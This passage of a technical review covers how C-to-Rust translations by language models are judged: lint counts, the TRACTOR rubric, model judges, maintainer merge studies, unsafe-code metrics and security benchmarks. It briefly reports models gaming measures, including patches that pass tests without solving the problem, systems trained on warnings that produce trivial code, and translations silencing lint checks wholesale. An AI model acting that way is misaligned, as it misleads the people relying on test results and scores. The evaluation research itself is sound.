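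For a team that wants to use the code, a false reject usually does less harm than a false accept, because somebody can read the failed test and see that it is unfair, whereas nobody has a reason to check code that passed. In a repair loop, though, an unfair test does more harm than lowering the score, since the model may rewrite correct code until it matches the arbitrary detail the test checks.

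## Judging idiomatic quality

A fixed interface settles the types at the boundaries between functions but leaves the bodies to the model. As with the two correct versions of `common`, the tests accept any style that gives the right results. This function returns the position of the first negative number in a list:

```rust
pub fn first_negative(readings: &[i32]) -> Option<usize>
```

A model that follows the C closely might write this body:

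```rust
let mut i: usize = 0;
while i < readings.len() {
    if readings[i] < 0 {
        return Some(i);
    }
    i = i + 1;
}
return None;
```

An experienced Rust programmer would probably write one line:

```rust
readings.iter().position(|&r| r < 0)
```

The two bodies return the same result for every input. The second is easier to maintain, because the reader can see from the word `position` what the code is looking for, and it has no counter to get wrong. The difference is trivial in one small function, but a team that inherits ten thousand lines in the first style will notice it.

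### Counting warnings and branches

The usual automatic measure of idiomatic quality is the number of warnings from Clippy. Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues (2026), in *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust*, counted 803 separate checks in it. Clippy sorts its checks into groups, and *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* uses five of them:

| Group | What it flags | Example |
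|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Code that is wrong or useless | Looping over a sequence that never ends |
| Suspicious | Code that looks wrong but may be intentional | An empty line between a function and the attribute that applies to it |
| Complexity | Code with a simpler equivalent | Converting a value to the type it already has |
| Perf | Code with a faster equivalent | Making a copy of a value only to compare it |
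| Style | Code that departs from convention | Writing `return` on the last line of a function |

Clippy gives the C-like version of `first_negative` two style warnings, one for the final `return None;` and one for `i = i + 1`, which it would shorten to `i += 1`. Both are quick to fix, but the body is still a C-style loop after the warnings are gone. Clippy checks for needless indexing in `for` loops but not in `while` loops.

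Papers use different groups of warnings, so their totals aren't comparable. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (Dehghan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) leaves style warnings out of its idiomaticity score and reports them under readability. It also adds a group that TRACTOR doesn't use, which checks the project's configuration file.

Longer programs get more warnings, so researchers usually divide the number of warnings by the number of lines. The result depends on which version's lines they count. Tadesse and colleagues divide by the lines of Rust in each translation. They studied seven programs from GNU coreutils, a collection of standard command-line tools, and the translations vary widely in length. For the program `pwd`, C2Rust, a tool that converts C to Rust by fixed rules, produced 5,859 lines, while the human-written version has 163. If the C2Rust version had 100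 warnings and the human version had three, the human version would score slightly worse, at 18 warnings per thousand lines against 17.

Dehghan and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the rate by the growth in length. Write $W$ for the number of warnings, and $L_R$ and $L_C$ for the thousands of lines of Rust and C. Their score is

$$\frac{L_R}{L_C} \times \frac{W}{L_R} = \frac{W}{L_C},$$

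which is simply the number of warnings per thousand lines of the original C. Every translation of a program has the same $L_C$, so a translator gains nothing by padding its code.

TRACTOR also measures cyclomatic complexity, which reflects the number of paths through a function. A function without branches scores 1, and each `if` or loop adds one. The C-like body of `first_negative` scores 3 and the one-line body scores 1, so the measure detects a difference that Clippy mostly misses. But TRACTOR reports the average over all functions in a project, and trivial functions lower that average. A project with one function that scores 11 and nine that score 1 has an average of 2.

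### What the warnings miss

Most of Clippy's checks detect code that is nearly idiomatic and suggest the final change. Code that is far from idiomatic may not match any of them. Dehghan and colleagues saw this when they compared their own translator, Rustine, with six earlier tools. C2Rust and the tools that build on its output got almost no performance warnings, although the code they produce is full of raw pointers. In one example, Rustine copied a buffer with a safe loop, and Clippy recommended a built-in function for copying slices. C2Rust copied the same buffer with a C function and raw pointers inside an unsafe block, and Clippy gave no warning.

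This distorted the number of performance warnings more than the total. Rustine still had the fewest warnings overall relative to the size of the C program, but ranking the tools by performance warnings alone would have put them in the wrong order.

The coreutils comparison shows that improving code can even add a warning. TranslationGym, one of the translators, uses a language model to translate a project function by function. In `cat`, it took a global pointer that any code could change and wrapped it in a small type that controls access to it. Clippy then warned that the wrapper lacked a standard way to create a default value, a warning that a bare pointer can't trigger. In another case, a human programmer wrote a detailed comment explaining why a function used a particular system call. Clippy flagged the comment's first paragraph as too long, but did not flag a much less informative comment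 in TranslationGym's code.

Tadesse and colleagues sorted Clippy's warnings into 18 categories and found none under thread safety, error handling or the risk of panics for any of the translations, including the human ones. Yet the C2Rust code contains global variables that several threads could change at once, and in one such case Clippy warned only about missing documentation. The lack of panic warnings is probably due to Clippy's default settings. Clippy can flag calls such as `unwrap`, which panics if a value is missing, but these checks are in a group called restriction, which is off by default because many of its rules are a matter of preference. An evaluator who cares about panics can turn on the few relevant checks individually.

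Clippy was still useful in this study, where it gave TranslationGym about ten times as many warnings for redundant code as any other version. Tadesse and colleagues suggest that TranslationGym rewrites each function separately and never merges the resulting boilerplate. Tests wouldn't reveal this redundancy, and a person reading one function at a time could miss it too.

A translator can also turn the warnings off. The attribute `#[allow(...)]` silences a check for one item, and `#![allow(...)]` at the top of a file silences it throughout. This is often reasonable. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* gives the example of a constant for π that has to match the C program's value exactly. Clippy flags it because Rust has a built-in constant, so the code silences that check and explains why in a comment. But the evaluators have also seen translations that silence checks for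 a whole project, and their automatic count can't distinguish these from the reasonable cases. C2Rust suppresses Clippy warnings by default, so Dehghan and colleagues had to change its settings before they could count any. The Rust compiler's `--force-warn` option overrides these attributes, so an evaluator can count the warnings with and without it and look into any large difference.

### How well warnings match human scores

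TRACTOR's evaluators cite another reason not to rely on warning counts, which is that the counts agree poorly with human scores. Their main evidence is a study by Perretta, Weimer and DeOrio (2019), in *Human vs. Automated Coding Style Grading in Computing Education*. It compared the two for 621 programs that students had submitted in a university course. If the tools and the graders agreed perfectly, more warnings would always mean a lower score and the correlation would be -1. The results were much closer to zero:

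| What the graders scored | What the tool counted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Line length | Lines over 90 characters | -0.22 |
| Nesting | Deeply nested blocks | -0.21 |
| Use of helper functions | Duplicated lines | -0.12 |
| Use of helper functions | Overlong functions | -0.07 |

This is weak evidence about Clippy, because the students wrote C++ and the tools were OCLint and a copied-code detector. The four correlations are also comparisons within one course, although *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* describes them as coming from four cohorts.

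Perretta and colleagues mostly blame the graders. They had planned to use the human scores as ground truth for testing the tools, but dropped the idea because the scores were so inconsistent. The graders were 15 students with written instructions, and five of them gave scores that differed significantly from those of the other ten. One program had 746 duplicated lines and still got full marks for its use of helper functions. The researchers concluded that the tools were more accurate than people on rules that take little judgement, such as whether a line is too long. They also found limits to what a tool can judge. For example, a check for short variable names would accept a function whose eight parameters are called `arg1` to `arg8`.

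So the low correlations are at least as much a reason for caution about untrained graders as about linters. A sensible approach is to let tools check the simple rules and have people assess what tools can't, such as whether a name is informative or a type suits its purpose.

### The TRACTOR rubric

TRACTOR adds a manual rubric to its automatic measures, which its evaluators published in September 2026. They grade a translation on six dimensions, each with five levels. Levels 1, 3 and 5 are anchors, and the other two are for code that falls between them:

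| Level | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anti-idiomatic | The code has several well-known faults, and a reviewer would reject it outright |
| 2 | Novice | The code attempts Rust idioms but misapplies them, and a reviewer would ask for substantial rework |
| 3 | Developing | The code uses common idioms correctly, with occasional lapses that a review would catch |
| 4 | Proficient | The code is fluent, and any departures from convention come with a reason |
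| 5 | Idiomatic | The code is good enough to teach from |

The rubric then lists signs of each level for every dimension. Here are some from the two ends of the scale:

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Project structure | One undivided file, with trivial tests or none | A layout that similar projects could use as a template |
| Ownership and data flow | Copies throughout, made to satisfy the borrow checker | Data arranged so that little of it needs sharing |
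| Error handling and unsafe code | Panics in normal use, and unsafe code without an explanation | Ways to fail that are obvious from the interface, and unsafe code that is absent or documented well enough for an audit |
| Types and abstractions | Unexplained numbers, and true-or-false parameters where a named type would be clearer | Types that make the code almost impossible to misuse |
| Expression and control flow | Indexed loops and deeply nested conditions | Loops and iterator chains that are each a deliberate choice |
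| Interface, naming and documentation | Public functions without documentation | Documentation from which a stranger can learn to use the library |

A fixed interface determines part of the grade before the model starts. The marks for types and naming depend largely on the signatures, while the mark for expression and control flow depends almost entirely on the function bodies. The ownership mark depends on both, because the rubric penalises a poorly chosen parameter type, which the model can't change, and needless copying inside the function, which it can. An evaluator comparing models that share an interface should count only the faults the models could have avoided. The full rubric is fairer for comparing whole translation systems that design their own interfaces.

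### Grading a short function

Take a function that adds up a list of numbers stored as text. The interface supplies the signature and a model has written the body:

```rust
pub fn total(lines: &[String]) -> Result<i64, ParseIntError> {
    let mut sum = 0;
    for i in 0..lines.len() {
        let line = lines[i].clone();
        let n: i64 = line.trim().parse()?;
        sum += n;
    }
    Ok(sum)
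}
```

For error handling, a 3 seems right. If a line isn't a number, the `?` returns the error to the caller, so the function doesn't panic. The error has a specific type rather than being plain text, and there is no unsafe code. Level 4 has further requirements, including errors with enough context to find the cause and documentation of when the function fails. The error from `total` shows that some line contained an invalid digit, but not which line. The model deserves only part of the credit for the 3, because the interface required a `Result` with a typed error.

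Expression and control flow gets a lower mark. The rubric's first two signs of level 1 are looping over `0..v.len()` to index `v[i]` and adding up by hand where `sum` would do. The function does both, which points to a 1. However, the rubric generally describes level 1 as code that a reviewer would reject outright, and many reviewers would just suggest a better loop. A grader who gives more weight to that description could reasonably choose 2. The needless `.clone()` belongs under ownership, so it shouldn't lower this mark as well.

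This body does the same job:

```rust
lines.iter().map(|line| line.trim().parse::<i64>()).sum()
```

Here `sum` stops at the first error and returns it, so the mark for error handling stays at 3. The mark for expression rises to at least 3. The rubric doesn't require chains like this everywhere, and level 4 explicitly allows a plain `for` loop where that reads better.

Automatic checks can limit the manual mark for error handling and unsafe code. An unresolved Clippy warning from the correctness or suspicious group caps the mark at 2, and signs of undefined behaviour found by a separate analysis tool cap it at 1. Either would lower the 3 for `total`.

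The cap is sensible if the warnings are reliable. Dehghan and colleagues found that most of Rustine's correctness warnings were false alarms or acceptable compromises, although TRACTOR describes the correctness group as having no false positives. For example, a C program may store a length as an ordinary integer and check that it isn't negative. Rust lengths can't be negative, so a translation that keeps the check gets a correctness warning for a harmless line. Other warnings were about mathematical constants written out in full in the C program. Neither kind of warning concerns error handling. An evaluator who adopts the cap should read each warning before applying the cap.

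### Whether graders agree

To keep grades consistent, TRACTOR's evaluators recommend that graders first study the C program and agree on how a skilled Rust developer would translate it. The graders then grade the translation independently, write down the evidence for each mark, and discuss any large differences. This should help, but *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* gives no figure for how often the graders agree.

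Such a figure would be useful because the scale requires fine distinctions. The graders in the student study used only three levels and often failed to distinguish programs with some mistakes from programs with many. Perretta and colleagues recommend a yes or no for each criterion unless the graders are thoroughly trained. TRACTOR's graders are presumably much more expert and have far more detailed descriptions, but the example of `total` shows that two careful people could read the rubric differently. A team that uses the rubric should record the independent marks before any discussion, since agreement afterwards doesn't show that the rubric is clear. Until there is evidence that graders agree independently, a difference of one level on one dimension is too small to rank two translators.

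### Models as judges

Unlike a linter, a language model can comment on what code is for, and it costs far less than an expert. Tadesse and colleagues tried GPT-4o as a second linter on the coreutils translations. They gave it the code in chunks, along with their 18 categories, and asked it to list the problems. It caught the unprotected global variables that Clippy missed. It also reported risks of panics and weak error handling in every version, including the human-written one.

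The model was less reliable at following instructions. It invented at least eight categories, such as `magic_numbers` and `inconsistency`, although these made up a small share of its output. The researchers examined selected warnings by hand but didn't report what share were right, so a model that lists more problems than Clippy may be finding more real ones or raising more false alarms.

The two judges agreed fairly well on the overall comparison. Both gave the human versions significantly fewer warnings than C2Rust's, and neither found a significant difference between the human versions and TranslationGym's. With only seven programs, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that TranslationGym's versions are as good as the human ones.

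The more recent *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, October 2026) reviews 628 studies and reports new experiments. In one experiment, a model revised its code using warnings from a static analyser (a tool like Clippy). The number of warnings fell, but a language model judging the finished code rated it lower than code chosen from several independent attempts. This lower rating held for all four models that wrote the code.

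The judge's scores may reflect real damage, such as awkward code that exists only to satisfy a rule. They may also reflect bias in the judge, since Kadam cites research in which the length of an answer distorts the scores that models give. Deciding between these explanations would require scores from expert readers. Even so, a second judge is useful because disagreement between the optimised measure and an independent one is a reason to look at the code.

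### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Another approach is to ask the people who would maintain the code. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has studied this twice.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, one in JavaScript and one in Python. People had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent couldn't see the tests, and METR excluded runs in which it had found the original solution online. It passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks, and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every test:

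| Problem | Among the 4 that passed | Among the 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting, linter or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems of code quality | 50% | 64% |

Apart from the first row, the problems were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. If that holds more widely, a test result is a poor guide to the rest of a submission's quality, but four passing attempts are far too few to be sure. The reviewers estimated that those four would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time a person took to do the whole task. Two other limitations are that the reviewers were METR staff rather than the projects' maintainers, and that both projects have unusually strict standards for documentation and tests.

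The 2026 study fixed several of these weaknesses. METR recruited four active maintainers of three Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues, and 265 of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which patches people had written.

The human patches serve as a control. All 47 had already been merged into the projects, so a perfectly consistent reviewer would accept them all, but the maintainers accepted 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 50%.

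On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewing. The gap also seemed to widen over time, but that result depends on which models are included and could be chance.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, broke other code in the project, or didn't properly solve the problem despite passing the tests. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than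 the Anthropic models.

To check its assumption that the tests never reject correct code, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues. They found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. That is reassuring for these three projects, but the audits of unfair tests suggest the problem is more common elsewhere in the benchmark.

### Taste, and feedback that the model never got

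One objection to the merge studies is that reviewers disagree. The control supports this objection, because maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. Some of those rejections may be due to standards that have changed since, or to the lack of the automatic checks that normally run alongside a review, and others probably reflect the reviewers' tastes.

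Inconsistent reviewing can't easily explain the whole gap, because the reviewers didn't know who had written the patches and the adjustment allows for some rejection of good work. METR also tried a lower bar, requiring a patch to be at least 80% of the way to being ready. About 85% of the human patches cleared it, so it leaves much less room for arguments over final details. The models' scores on this bar were still only about half of their test scores. When a patch doesn't solve the reported problem, rejecting it isn't a matter of taste.

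The objection that the models had only one attempt is harder to answer. A human contributor normally submits a patch, receives comments and revises it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that the open-source issues and patches behind these tasks often develop through long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The human patches in the control were the final results of such a process, while the models' patches were first drafts. METR accepts this and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable code. A one-line reminder might have been enough to fix many of the problems in the 2025 study, such as missing documentation.

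Some of the conditions favoured the models, though. In the 2026 study, METR removed leftover debugging files from the models' patches and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

About half of the patches that passed the tests seem to have been good first drafts. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the share may well be higher now. A team with its own conventions would do well to write them down, give them to the model along with the interface, and allow at least one round of review before judging the code's value.

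### What improves quality, and what it costs

Asking the model for clean code does little to improve its quality. In Kadam's experiments, instructions about quality increased the number of maintainability warnings for every model when each model had a single attempt, and they left complexity and the judges' scores almost unchanged.

More elaborate methods often look better partly because they use more computing. A system that writes a program, criticises it and revises it three times makes several model calls, but its developers may compare it with a single attempt. Kadam gave every method the same number of calls and compared each with a simple one, best-of-n, in which the model writes several independent programs and a ranking based mainly on an analyser's warnings picks one. With four, eight or sixteen calls, best-of-n matched or beat planning, self-criticism, a separate reviewing agent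 and several other methods in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. These comparisons used measures that the ranking didn't optimise, so they weren't biased towards best-of-n.

Kadam also tested 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Fifty-one improved their main target compared with a single attempt, but only one clearly beat best-of-n, and 22 were clearly worse than it. Even if all 66 were as good as best-of-n, one or two would look clearly better by luck, given a 95% margin of error.

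The review shows why developers may not notice when improving one aspect of quality makes another worse. Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any aspect other than the one the technique was meant to improve. When studies reported an improvement, correctness was unchanged, mixed or worse in about a quarter of cases and not reported in nearly three in ten. Some systems also learned to score well without writing better code. A few that trained a model to reduce warnings ended up with trivial code, which triggers few warnings.

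How much correctness suffers depends on the test. On the enlarged HumanEval suite that Liu and colleagues built, nearly every technique lowered the scores of the two strongest models. Revising code in response to an analyser lowered them by up to 10 percentage points, even though the revised code had to keep passing the visible tests. But on problems from programming contests held after the models' training ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. Kadam attributes much of the loss on HumanEval to the models probably having seen it in training, since rewriting a correct solution remembered from training can only introduce errors.

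With best-of-n, correctness on hidden tests fell for two of the four models as the number of attempts increased. This fits the earlier calculation about repeated attempts, and it is a reason to discard programs that fail the tests before ranking the rest.

Quality also tends to decline as an agent keeps working on the same program. Kadam describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code. In most runs, the code became more verbose and its structure got worse. Instructions about quality made the initial code cleaner but didn't slow the decline. This is a reason to judge a large translation when it is finished, even if its first files looked good.

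### Hiding the C code

Kadam's experiments don't cover translation from C to Rust, where the C program itself can also be a source of unidiomatic code. Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Source Code*, tested what happens when the model isn't given the C code. They took 300 small C programs from a collection of programming-contest solutions and had a model describe each one in words. The descriptions covered inputs, outputs, conditions and errors, and were not allowed to mention loops, variable names or C functions. A model then translated the program from the code, the description, or both.

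A description can be wrong, so the researchers checked it before using it:

1. A model writes a new C program from the description alone.
2. The new program runs on the original program's tests.
3. If it fails, a model compares the description with the original code and explains what is wrong.
4. A model corrects the description, and the check repeats up to three times.

With GPT-5.2, the results were:

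| What the model translated from | Test pass rate |
|---|---|
| C code | 98.6% |
| Description, unchecked | 86% at best |
| Description, checked | 95.3% |
| C code and checked description | 98.3% |

Translating from the description alone reduced Clippy's style warnings by a factor of 2.4, relative to the length of the original C. The code was also less complex and had far fewer unsafe blocks. This supports the idea that models copy C habits from the source code they are given. Correctness fell by about three points, and would probably fall somewhat more on new inputs, because the researchers checked the descriptions against the same tests they later used for scoring. Giving the model both the code and the description recovered nearly all of the lost correctness and still produced better code than translating from the C alone.

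These programs are small and self-contained, and the model could choose its own functions and types. A description helps less in a project with a fixed interface, because the signatures already rule out some C habits. They don't rule out the indexed loop in `first_negative`, so a description could still help with function bodies. For a large project, it would also have to cover ownership and shared data, which the researchers' format leaves out.

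## Checking memory safety and security

This function returns one byte of a network packet:

```rust
pub fn byte_at(packet: &[u8], i: usize) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *packet.as_ptr().add(i) }
}
```

The function matches its signature, compiles, and passes any test that reads a byte the packet contains. But a caller can also request byte 5,000 of a three-byte packet. The usual Rust expression, `packet[i]`, would panic. This version returns whatever is in memory at that address, which could be part of a password. If the packet's header determines `i`, anyone who can send a packet can choose `i`.

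A test suite that catches most wrong answers can still miss a serious vulnerability, because tests mostly sample a program's intended uses and attackers look for unintended inputs.

Callers can't tell from the signature either that the body is unsafe. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from FLOURINE, one of the translators in Hassnain's re-test. The function takes a `Box<[u16]>`, an ordinary owned list of numbers, and the model's instructions required safe Rust without raw pointers. But the body allocates memory by hand, passes it to a string type that frees it automatically, and then frees it again by hand. FLOURINE searches the model's answer for the word `unsafe`, but it only records the violation and doesn't correct it.

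### Counting unsafe code

Researchers measure unsafe code in several ways, which give different results even for `byte_at`:

| Measure | What it counts | `byte_at` |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe blocks | Blocks marked `unsafe` | 1 |
| Unsafe lines | Lines inside unsafe blocks or unsafe functions | 1 |
| Raw-pointer declarations | Variables, parameters and fields with a raw-pointer type | 0 |
| Raw-pointer dereferences | Places where the code follows a raw pointer | 1 |
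| Operations that need `unsafe` | Actions that the compiler would reject elsewhere | 2 |

The two operations are the call to `add`, which is an unsafe function, and the dereference.

Counting unsafe blocks is the least informative measure, because a programmer could put a whole function body in one block. Counting the lines inside them overstates the unsafe code, because it includes harmless arithmetic. Raw-pointer declarations aren't dangerous by themselves, because safe Rust can create and store a raw pointer but can't dereference it. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* counts the operations that require an unsafe context. Its evaluators modified the Rust compiler to report each one, so the result doesn't depend on how much code the programmer put in each block.

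*ORBIT* reports unsafe lines for its 24 CRUST-Bench programs:

| Translator | Programs that compiled | Average share of unsafe lines |
|---|---|---|
| C2Rust | 15 | 69.6% |
| CRUST-Bench's repair procedure | 11 | 0.68% |
| ORBIT with expert interfaces | 24 | 0.06% |
| ORBIT with generated interfaces | 24 | 0.11% |

The averages cover different sets of programs, but limiting them to the six programs that all four translated and compiled gives similar figures: 73.0%, 1.25%, 0% and 0.10%. C2Rust's high figure is expected, since it copies C's pointer operations almost one for one.

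Percentages can still mislead. Of C2Rust's 15 translated programs, `tisp` has the lowest share of unsafe lines, 20.4%, but the largest number, 5,644, because the translation is 27,741 lines long. ORBIT's average with generated interfaces can also mislead, because only three programs have any unsafe lines, and 45 of the 66 are in `fslib`. A reviewer should read those 45 lines, since one bad pointer can be enough for an attack.

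None of these measures shows whether the unsafe code was necessary, and a library that C programs call does need some. In the TRACTOR translation whose unsafe wrapper duplicated the safe function instead of calling it, the unused safe copy would improve the percentage by adding safe lines. The evaluators concluded that distinguishing such a wrapper from a proper one takes human judgement, so they describe the unsafe code as well as counting it.

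A translator can also prevent the problem by restricting what goes into a wrapper. *ENCRUST* builds its wrappers from fixed templates that convert raw pointers to safe types and pass them on, so they can't contain a second implementation. Once the safe functions work, a separate step changes the callers to use them directly and removes the wrappers.

### What sanitizers and Miri can see

Running the code with extra checks can show whether an unsafe operation goes wrong. AddressSanitizer (ASan) is a compiler option that puts forbidden zones around a program's objects and marks freed memory. If the program touches either, it stops with a report. Miri is an interpreter that executes an intermediate form of Rust code and checks each step. *A Grounded Conceptual Model for Ownership Types in Rust* (2023) describes it as detecting undefined behaviour such as out-of-bounds accesses and use of freed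 memory.

Suppose a test calls `byte_at` on a three-byte packet with `i` equal to 3, one past the end. An ordinary run may return a number and continue, but ASan and Miri should both stop it. With `i` equal to 5,000, the address may fall inside some other object that the program is still using. In that case ASan reports nothing, because the address is valid. Miri tracks which object each pointer belongs to, so it still reports an error.

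Miri also checks rules that exist only in Rust. For example, unsafe code can create two mutable references to the same number and write through them in turn. Every address is valid, so ASan reports no error, but the compiler may have optimised the code on the assumption that only one such reference exists.

Miri's main weakness is handling code in other languages. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024), the source of the 46 cases in 37 libraries mentioned earlier, had to combine Miri with a second interpreter to follow calls into C. Many of the bugs it found violated Rust's rules about references. Miri has since gained experimental support for calling C, but *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) reports that Miri is still several orders of magnitude slower than normal execution. For a translated library, it makes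 sense to run Miri on Rust tests of the inner functions and ASan on tests that go through the C interface.

Both tools check only what the program does on the inputs it receives. *Yuga* (2023), which describes a detector for wrong lifetime annotations, tested Miri on 27 planted bugs. Miri caught all 27 when the researchers supplied code that triggered them, and none without it. Testers using these tools don't need to know the correct output, but they still need to find an input that triggers the bug.

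### Bugs that survive translation

Chen, He and colleagues looked at what happens to a memory bug when a tool translates the C program that contains it. They took 116 small programs from Juliet, a test suite published by the US standards agency NIST. Each has a known fault:

| Fault | Programs |
|---|---|
| Writing or reading past the end of a buffer | 46 |
| Following a null pointer | 40 |
| Using memory after freeing it | 14 |
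| Freeing memory twice | 12 |
| Treating data as the wrong type | 4 |

Four tools translated every program, which gave 464 Rust programs. Of these, 342 didn't compile, often for minor reasons such as a missing compiler setting. An agent with Claude Sonnet 4 made up to five attempts to repair each one, after which 51 still failed. The researchers ran ASan on the C and Rust versions and compared the reports by hand. To find new bugs, they used six relevant Clippy checks and an agent that could run ASan and Miri:

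| Tool | How it translates | Compiled after repair | Original bug gone | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2Rust-analyze | Fixed rules and program analysis | 87 | 39 | 52 |
| CROWN | Fixed rules and program analysis | 105 | 4 | 11 |
| C2SaferRust | C2Rust, then a language model | 105 | 84 | 8 |
| FLOURINE | A language model | 116 | 109 | 6 |

Of the 413 programs that compiled, 177 kept the original bug, but 149 of those came from the two tools without a language model. The two tools with a language model removed the bug in 87% of their programs, so the overall rate overstates how often they leave it in.

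The failures mostly come from each tool's fallback. CROWN looks for pointers that it can prove safe to convert, and keeps the raw pointer when the code gets too complex. It converted none of the types in these programs. C2SaferRust asks a model to rewrite C2Rust's output one piece at a time. If a function still doesn't compile after five repair attempts, C2SaferRust restores the C2Rust version, including the bug.

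Translation also created bugs. In one C program, a function allocates temporary memory inside an `if` block, using a C feature that keeps the memory until the function returns. C2Rust replaced this memory with a `Vec` declared in the same block. Rust frees the `Vec` when the block ends, so the lines after the block write to freed memory. Chen and colleagues note that a newer version of C2Rust addresses this case.

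Two of the study's counting choices affect its results. First, it counts a program as fixed if it panics instead of following a null pointer. This is an improvement because the attacker no longer controls what happens in memory, but a server that anyone can crash still has a security problem. Second, 46 of the 77 new bugs are panics that would pass from Rust into C code, which the study counts as undefined behaviour. Since a 2024 release, Rust normally aborts the program when a panic would leave a function with an ordinary C interface, so with a newer compiler many of these 46 would probably be crashes instead.

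It isn't obvious that a translator should remove a bug without being asked. TRACTOR's evaluators consider a silent change in behaviour the most dangerous way to handle undefined behaviour. Keeping the flaw preserves what the program did, while adding an explicit error or relying on Rust's run-time checks exposes the problem. The evaluators don't say which of these alternatives is best. For a team that wants to know where its C was vulnerable, a translation that reports the bug may be more useful than one that silently works around it.

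The Juliet programs isolate one fault each, which makes the bug easier for a model to recognise than it would be in a large project. In *SafeTrans*, Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026) used more natural code, 2,653 C solutions to programming-contest problems. They ran a model checker on these solutions and found 10,375 potential flaws, including 2,859 arithmetic overflows and 753 null-pointer errors. Many of these probably occur only with inputs that the contest rules exclude, so they aren't all exploitable.

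Six language models then translated the programs. Miri and two tools that analyse Rust without running it reported no vulnerabilities in the translations. The researchers also checked some of the translations by hand, looking only for overflows and null pointers, and found both.

Overflows often remained because Rust's release builds normally let integers wrap around. Rust's `checked_add` function reports an overflow, but only 0.15% of the correct translations used it or similar functions. An overflow in safe Rust can't by itself corrupt memory, but it can turn a large price into a small one or defeat a size check.

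The null-pointer example comes from a B+ tree, a structure that keeps keys in order. To make room for a new key, the C code moves the existing ones up, starting from the end:

```c
for (i = leaf->num_keys; i > insertion_point; i--) { ... }
```

GPT-4o translated the loop as:

```rust
for i in ((*leaf).num_keys..insertion_point).rev() { ... }
```

A Rust range runs from the smaller number to the larger, and `.rev()` then reverses it. If the leaf has one key and the new one belongs at position 0, the range `1..0` is empty, so the loop moves nothing and leaves a null pointer in the second slot. A later search follows that pointer and crashes. The correct range is `(insertion_point + 1..=(*leaf).num_keys).rev()`. This looks more like a new mistake than a surviving one, but it shows how an ordinary logic error becomes a memory error when the surrounding code is unsafe. Farrukh and colleagues show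 that clean tool reports aren't enough, but they don't give a rate for either kind of flaw, so their study doesn't establish how often those reports are wrong.

### Functional and security tests on the same code

Better evidence about rates comes from benchmarks in other languages that run both functional and security tests on the same code. The functional tests check that the program does its job, and the security tests attack it. A program counts as secure only if it passes both, because a program that does nothing would pass every security test.

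*BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks, each to write a web back end, the part of a site that runs on the server. They cover 28 applications in each of 14 programming frameworks. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from real Python projects. Each task is based on a feature that a human developer added with a vulnerability, which the project later fixed. The agent has to write the same feature from a description that doesn't mention the risk.

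One of these tasks is a function in the web framework Django that checks a password. If an account has no usable password, the function should return false, but only after doing a dummy calculation that takes as long as a real check. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned false immediately. The return value is correct, so a functional test passes, but an attacker who times the responses can learn which usernames exist.

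*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) introduces LSCBench, the largest recent benchmark, which has 450 tasks built from 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages, not including Rust. For each vulnerability, an agent has to fill in the missing functions, rewrite the missing files, or rebuild a larger part of the project. Six recent models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and security tests on 25.1% of tasks.

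These are some of the latest results, with the original SusVibes result for comparison:

| Test | System | Functional | Functional and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, 2025 | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Extended SusVibes, April 2026 | Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| LSCBench, October 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| BaxBench, 28 tasks, October 2026 | Direct request to a model | 93% | 61% |
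| 48 other tasks, October 2026 | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% |

The second row comes from the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which the security company Endor Labs maintains. The fourth comes from *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), and the last from *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026).

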